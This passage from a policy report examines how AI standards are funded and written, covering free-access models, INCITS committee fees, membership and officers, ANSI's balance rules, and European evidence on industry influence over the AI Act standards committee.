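American AI laws already work largely this way. Colorado's original AI act mentioned ISO/IEC 42001, but the Pro Codes Act would probably not have helped a Colorado resident read the standard.

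### Who else could pay?

Some standards bodies charge their members and give the text away. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, lets anyone download its standards, including its 2025 specification on the security of AI systems. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, does the same. Both charge membership fees that depend largely on an organisation's size. This moves the cost from readers to members, and most of it to large companies. Those companies may be happy to pay, because free standards spread faster. The danger, which ANSI describes, is that a body comes to depend on the firms whose products it is supposed to set rules for.

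The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, avoids part of this trade-off. Its standards are free, and anyone can join its working groups by email without paying. It relies instead on meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, a non-profit whose income comes largely from the registry for web addresses ending in ".org". Open committees therefore do not have to depend on selling documents, but few standards bodies have a comparable source of income, and ASME could not simply copy the task force's finances.

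A government could instead pay the publisher for a public licence. New Zealand has done this for some building standards, which are now free to download. Taxpayers bear the cost, the developer keeps its income, and the committee works as before. A licence would also address ASME's complaint about compensation, and it is consistent with the EU court's April 2026 ruling on who must bear the cost of free access.

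The price of a licence could be a problem, because once a law names a standard, its publisher is the only seller and can ask for more. A legislature would do better to agree on a licence before it passes the law. The sums might be modest for AI standards, since a state that wanted to refer to ISO/IEC 42001 would be negotiating over a single document, but ISO would want to protect its sales to companies seeking certification.

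Governments can also write the documents themselves. Taxpayers already fund NIST's free AI Risk Management Framework. In 2025 NIST's Information Technology Laboratory adopted procedures for developing American National Standards, the label ANSI gives to documents developed under its rules on openness, balance and consensus. The laboratory already publishes a free standard of this kind for exchanging fingerprints and other biometric data. A standard can therefore go through ANSI's process and still be free to read, as long as someone other than its readers pays for the work.

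Pauley argues that government standards would burden taxpayers and create a large bureaucracy. That worry is reasonable for replacing NFPA's 300 codes, but much less so for a handful of AI documents, some of which NIST already produces. Political control is a more serious objection. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. A private committee would not have had to take that instruction, though its members have their own interests.

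## Do fees and committee rules favour large companies?

An organisation that wants to vote on the US position on an AI standard has to join the AI committee at INCITS, which a technology trade association runs. Any US organisation with a direct interest can apply, but membership costs money and takes a good deal of staff time, and large companies can spare both more easily than a tenants' association can. It is harder to tell whether large companies also decide the outcome, because INCITS publishes the committee's membership but very little about what members do there.

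### The price of a seat

In its 2024 fee sheets, INCITS charged organisations $2,275 a year for each technical committee they joined. Companies with revenue under $3 million could ask to pay $1,340, and educational bodies paid $495. Neither discount was meant for charities or consumer groups, so a non-profit would apparently have paid the same full price as Microsoft. The 2024 fee was about 90% higher than the 2008 fee of $1,200 (INCITS, 2007), while US consumer prices rose roughly half as much over the same years.

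INCITS gives non-profits a discount on its committee for digital product passports, which are electronic records of what a product contains and where it came from. *DPP Membership Fees* lists $8,500 for government bodies and for companies with revenue above $10 million, $5,000 for smaller companies and trade unions, and $2,500 for NGOs, consumer representatives and universities. The NGO rate is slightly higher than the AI committee's standard fee, but it is less than a third of what a large company pays on the same committee. The same discount on the AI committee would reduce a non-profit's fee to about $670.

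INCITS's *Organization, Policies and Procedures* (2021) also lets any organisation, including a non-profit, apply in writing for a full or partial fee waiver. The INCITS secretariat makes a recommendation, and the president of ITI, the trade association, decides. INCITS tells only the applicant the result, so outsiders cannot work out how often requests succeed. A consumer group that wants to argue against technology companies therefore has to ask the head of their trade association for a waiver, which is awkward even if the president grants every request. INCITS invited comments on a revised version of these rules until 2 January 2026, so some details may have changed.

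### Time costs more than the fee

Suppose a non-profit sends one person to the AI committee, who spends 150 hours a year reading drafts, writing comments and attending meetings. At $60 an hour, that time costs $9,000. With $3,000 for travel and the $2,275 fee, the total is $14,275, of which the fee is about 16%. The hours, hourly rate and travel budget are assumptions. If the person attended only online, the fee would be about a fifth of the total.

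INCITS's attendance rules make it hard to save much of that time by skipping meetings. An organisation that misses two of three successive meetings gets a written warning, and loses its vote if it misses the next one. A similar rule applies to ballots. A non-profit with one standards specialist could lose its vote because that person was ill or busy with another committee.

A company can avoid this problem by naming alternates. INCITS doesn't limit their number or charge extra for them, so a company that sends ten people pays the equivalent of $227.50 per person. The ten share one vote, but if each puts in 150 hours, the company spends 1,500 hours on the committee's work. It can assign a different person to each draft, while the non-profit has to choose which drafts to read.

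ANSI accepts that lack of money keeps consumers out. In 2022 it set up a fund with five sponsors, including ASTM and the Toy Association, to reimburse consumer representatives who help to write American National Standards. According to ANSI's *Consumer Participation Fund*, the fund has also covered TAG fees since 2025. Applicants must have no financial stake in the committee's work and should ask the TAG for a waiver first. ANSI states no dollar limit, but it does not pay for travel to TAG meetings. In the example above, the fund could cover $2,275, but the non-profit would still have to find the other $12,000.

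The fund also gives priority to health and safety standards. That could include AI in medical devices, but a group concerned about AI in hiring or tenant screening might struggle to qualify. The need is large. Consumers made up less than 2% of participants in ISO's technical committees in 2023, according to a presentation by ANSI (2025). That figure covers all of ISO's subjects, so the share in AI could be higher or lower.

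### Who sits on the AI committee

An April 2024 copy of INCITS's committee web page *Artificial Intelligence* lists 42 participants. INCITS does not sort them by type, so the grouping below is based on what each one does.

| Type of participant | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 25 | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, John Deere, Visa |
| Federal agencies | 5 | NIST, Food and Drug Administration, National Security Agency |
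| Standards, testing and trade bodies | 3 | ANSI, Underwriters Laboratories, Consumer Technology Association |
| Universities and research institutes | 3 | San Jose State University, George Mason University |
| Health-care providers | 1 | Kaiser Permanente |
| Public-interest non-profits | 1 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| Individuals or type unclear | 4 | Two entries give only a surname |

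Companies made up about 60% of the committee, but not all of them sell AI. Around 18 are mainly technology businesses, while others include the tractor maker John Deere and the payments company Visa. The membership list supports the claim that industry has a majority, but not that technology companies alone do.

The list includes very few public-interest groups. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supports research on catastrophic risks, which is a different subject from discrimination or working conditions. No trade union, civil-rights group or consumer group is on the list. The Consumer Technology Association, despite its name, represents the companies that make consumer technology.

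The list is more than two years old. It omits OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, although another INCITS committee page, *AI*, lists a Google employee as vice chair. INCITS does not show which participants can vote and which are advisory members, who pay to attend but cannot vote. A critic could get better data, because ANSI requires every TAG to give interested parties a list of its members with affiliations and interest categories.

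All four officers work for companies: the chair for CertientAI, the vice chair for Google, the secretary for Accenture and the international representative for Microsoft. No one from a public agency, a university or a non-profit holds an office, though this does not prove that the officers favour their employers.

### More than one vote's worth of influence

INCITS gives each organisation one vote, regardless of its size or how many people it sends. It also bars a consultancy from voting if another voting member pays for its participation. These rules stop a large company from simply buying extra votes and are a fair answer to the complaint that money decides ballots.

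The 25 companies might not be able to win a vote alone. ANSI's model rules, which a TAG can adopt or replace with its own, require two-thirds of those voting to approve a technical position. If all 42 participants voted under that rule, 28 would have to agree, so the companies would need at least three other votes. But any 15 participants could block a position, and ANSI advises the United States to abstain when there is no national consensus. Companies could therefore stop the country from supporting a strict requirement more easily than they could push through a weak one. They would first have to agree with each other, and a company that buys AI may want stricter rules than one that sells it.

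Companies can also gain influence through INCITS's Executive Board. Under the 2021 rules, the committees' work is advisory and needs the Board's approval. The Board also chooses each committee's chair, after the committee's members state their preference in a confidential ballot. The Board's chair appoints the vice chair, the secretary and the international representative. Candidates need a statement from their employer accepting the extra workload and expense, which a large company such as Google can provide more easily than a small charity.

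Laura Lindsay, a Microsoft employee, chairs the Board and an Amazon Web Services employee is vice chair, according to INCITS's *EB*. Lindsay was also chair-elect of SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, when it met in May 2026. In 2024, a Board seat cost $46,000 for producers with revenue above $25 million and $11,100 for general-interest members. Even the lower price is almost five times the fee for the AI committee.

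Public agencies pay large sums too. In November 2025, NIST (2025) announced that it would buy a Board seat for 2026 and contribute to the cost of hosting a JTC 1 meeting. Federal Compass' contract record, *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership*, shows that NIST then paid ITI $50,800. The record does not break down the sum, but it gives an idea of what full participation costs an organisation with a public mission.

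INCITS also lets members who pay for international work help choose who leads it. When the United States takes on the secretariat of a new international committee, at least three INCITS members form a steering committee and promise to cover the costs for three years. They nominate the US candidate to chair the international committee and, if the corresponding US TAG is new, the TAG's chair. Each steering committee member has one vote regardless of its contribution, and the Board must confirm the nominations. NIST's *International Committee for Informational Technology Standards (INCITS) Membership*, a June 2026 purchasing notice, lists "Steering Committee SC 42" separately from the AI committee, which suggests that the arrangement continues. Because NIST is a federal agency, the notice also means that companies may not be the only ones paying.

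All this gives large companies opportunities to influence the standards, but it does not show that they changed any text. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the companies' comments with the finished standards, but INCITS normally restricts working papers to members. A committee can vote to publish many of its documents, but not those that set out US positions on international drafts. These restrictions make it hard for anyone, including INCITS, to prove or disprove that companies dominate the work.

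### ANSI's weak test for dominance

ANSI has rules against the problems that critics describe. Its *International Procedures* (2025) requires every TAG to have "no undue financial barriers to participation". It also prohibits TAGs from setting unreasonable technical qualifications or requiring members to belong to another organisation. ANSI does not say when a financial barrier becomes "undue". A TAG that uses the model rules must offer a way to request a lower fee. A TAG with its own rules has no such explicit duty, though INCITS offers waivers under its own rules.

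ANSI also prohibits dominance by any single interest, and defines dominance as dominant authority, leadership or influence through "superior leverage, strength, or representation". This definition would cover a company that won arguments because it had ten specialists at the meeting. But ANSI normally considers the requirement met if the TAG has a reasonable balance of interests, and it sets no numerical limit. Nobody has to test for dominance unless someone claims in writing that one interest category dominated the development of the US position.

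Any US citizen or organisation with a direct and material interest may complain without joining the committee. But the complainant has to know what happened in the committee's meetings, and most of the papers from those meetings are private. An appeal generally starts with the TAG and its administrator. For the AI committee, the administrator is the trade association's own standards arm. ANSI will not normally hear the case until that process is finished. ANSI can also audit a TAG without a complaint, but it does not have to do so on a fixed schedule.

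The rules for American National Standards are more specific. ANSI (2025) says the historical criteria for balance are that no interest category makes up a majority of the body that approves a standard, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. A developer whose committee is unbalanced must try to recruit other members, unless ANSI has approved a different measure of balance. These criteria are guides for seeking balance, not strict quotas, but outsiders can at least compare them with the number of committee members in each category.

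The numerical criteria have little effect on AI standards from SC 42. INCITS applies them to its Executive Board, not to the AI committee. The Board adopts an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 as an American one only after the text is final. The American version must be identical to the international one, so technical comments can affect only future US positions.

INCITS's interest categories weaken the criteria further. INCITS has separate categories for producers of hardware, producers of software and producers of both, and it counts distributors, service providers and consultants separately. If each type of producer held 30% of a Board's seats, no category would have a majority, but producers would hold 90% in total. ANSI forbids developers from creating categories to avoid the balance requirements, and INCITS may have had good reasons for these. Still, adding the producer categories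 together would give a better measure of the industry's weight.

### What the European evidence adds

The best-known figures on corporate influence over AI standards come from Europe. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, examined JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up to write standards for the EU's AI Act. Of the 143 members it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Together they made up 55% of the committee, while civil society made up 9% (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

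Industry has a majority only if it includes consultancies, because companies alone accounted for 38%. Including consultancies is reasonable if they speak for corporate clients, but some may represent public bodies or no client at all. Like the INCITS list, the count shows who was present but not whose proposals the committee accepted.

The group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The group objected that the European Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish the names of JTC 21's members or the interests they represented. It also wanted the committee's minutes made public and argued that large technology companies prevailed.

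The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work before approving it, and was trying to involve more of civil society. She also stressed that the process should be transparent. The finding weakens the complaint against the Commission but does not show that JTC 21 was balanced, because the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, not the committee's.

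To widen participation, JTC 21 set up a task group on inclusiveness, which publishes a free newsletter with support from the European Trade Union Confederation, according to The European Files. The newsletter helps people follow the work, but they still need time to take part.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended more civil-society participation in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It called its research inconclusive because it relied on limited public information and comments from a few experts. It also doubted that extra seats would solve the main problem. It thought that decisions such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable required political and legal guidance that a more diverse committee was unlikely to provide.

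That concern also applies to the United States, but the European numbers aren't direct evidence about INCITS. Corporate Europe Observatory counted individuals, while INCITS publishes a list of participating organisations, which makes it more open in that respect. However, the EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work, and ANSI's fund is a much narrower substitute.

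Companies that helped shape the US position may also influence a European standard without sending anyone to the European committee, if JTC 21 adopts an SC 42 text. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether JTC 21 relied too much on ISO standards, given that small businesses, academics and civil society had less representation at ISO. The Commission (2025) replied that its instructions to CEN and CENELEC covered the relationship between international and European work.

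### Taking part without a seat

People and small organisations that cannot afford to join the AI committee can still comment on some drafts for free. ANSI requires TAGs to announce appropriate international work in its bulletin, *Standards Action*, and to consider written objections from the public. The TAG must tell each objector what it decided and why. But commenters have no vote, and the working group has usually settled a draft's structure and main ideas before the public sees it.

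Standards bodies can also fairly argue that AI committees need technical experts, many of whom work for companies. Campaigners would probably write a poor standard for testing a neural network. The argument is weaker for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005, which deal with management and the effects of AI on people. A housing adviser may know more than a software engineer about how a screening system harms tenants. In one invitation to join the AI committee, INCITS described its member organisations as coming from industry, government and academia, which leaves out most people with that kind of knowledge.

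NIST is trying to collect such knowledge earlier. In a pilot project that began in 2025, it asks the public for ideas, writes a preliminary "zero draft" and offers it to a private standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and datasets. Anyone can comment before a committee has settled on an approach, without paying a membership fee or attending months of meetings. But the standards body can still rewrite the draft, and only its members take part in that stage.
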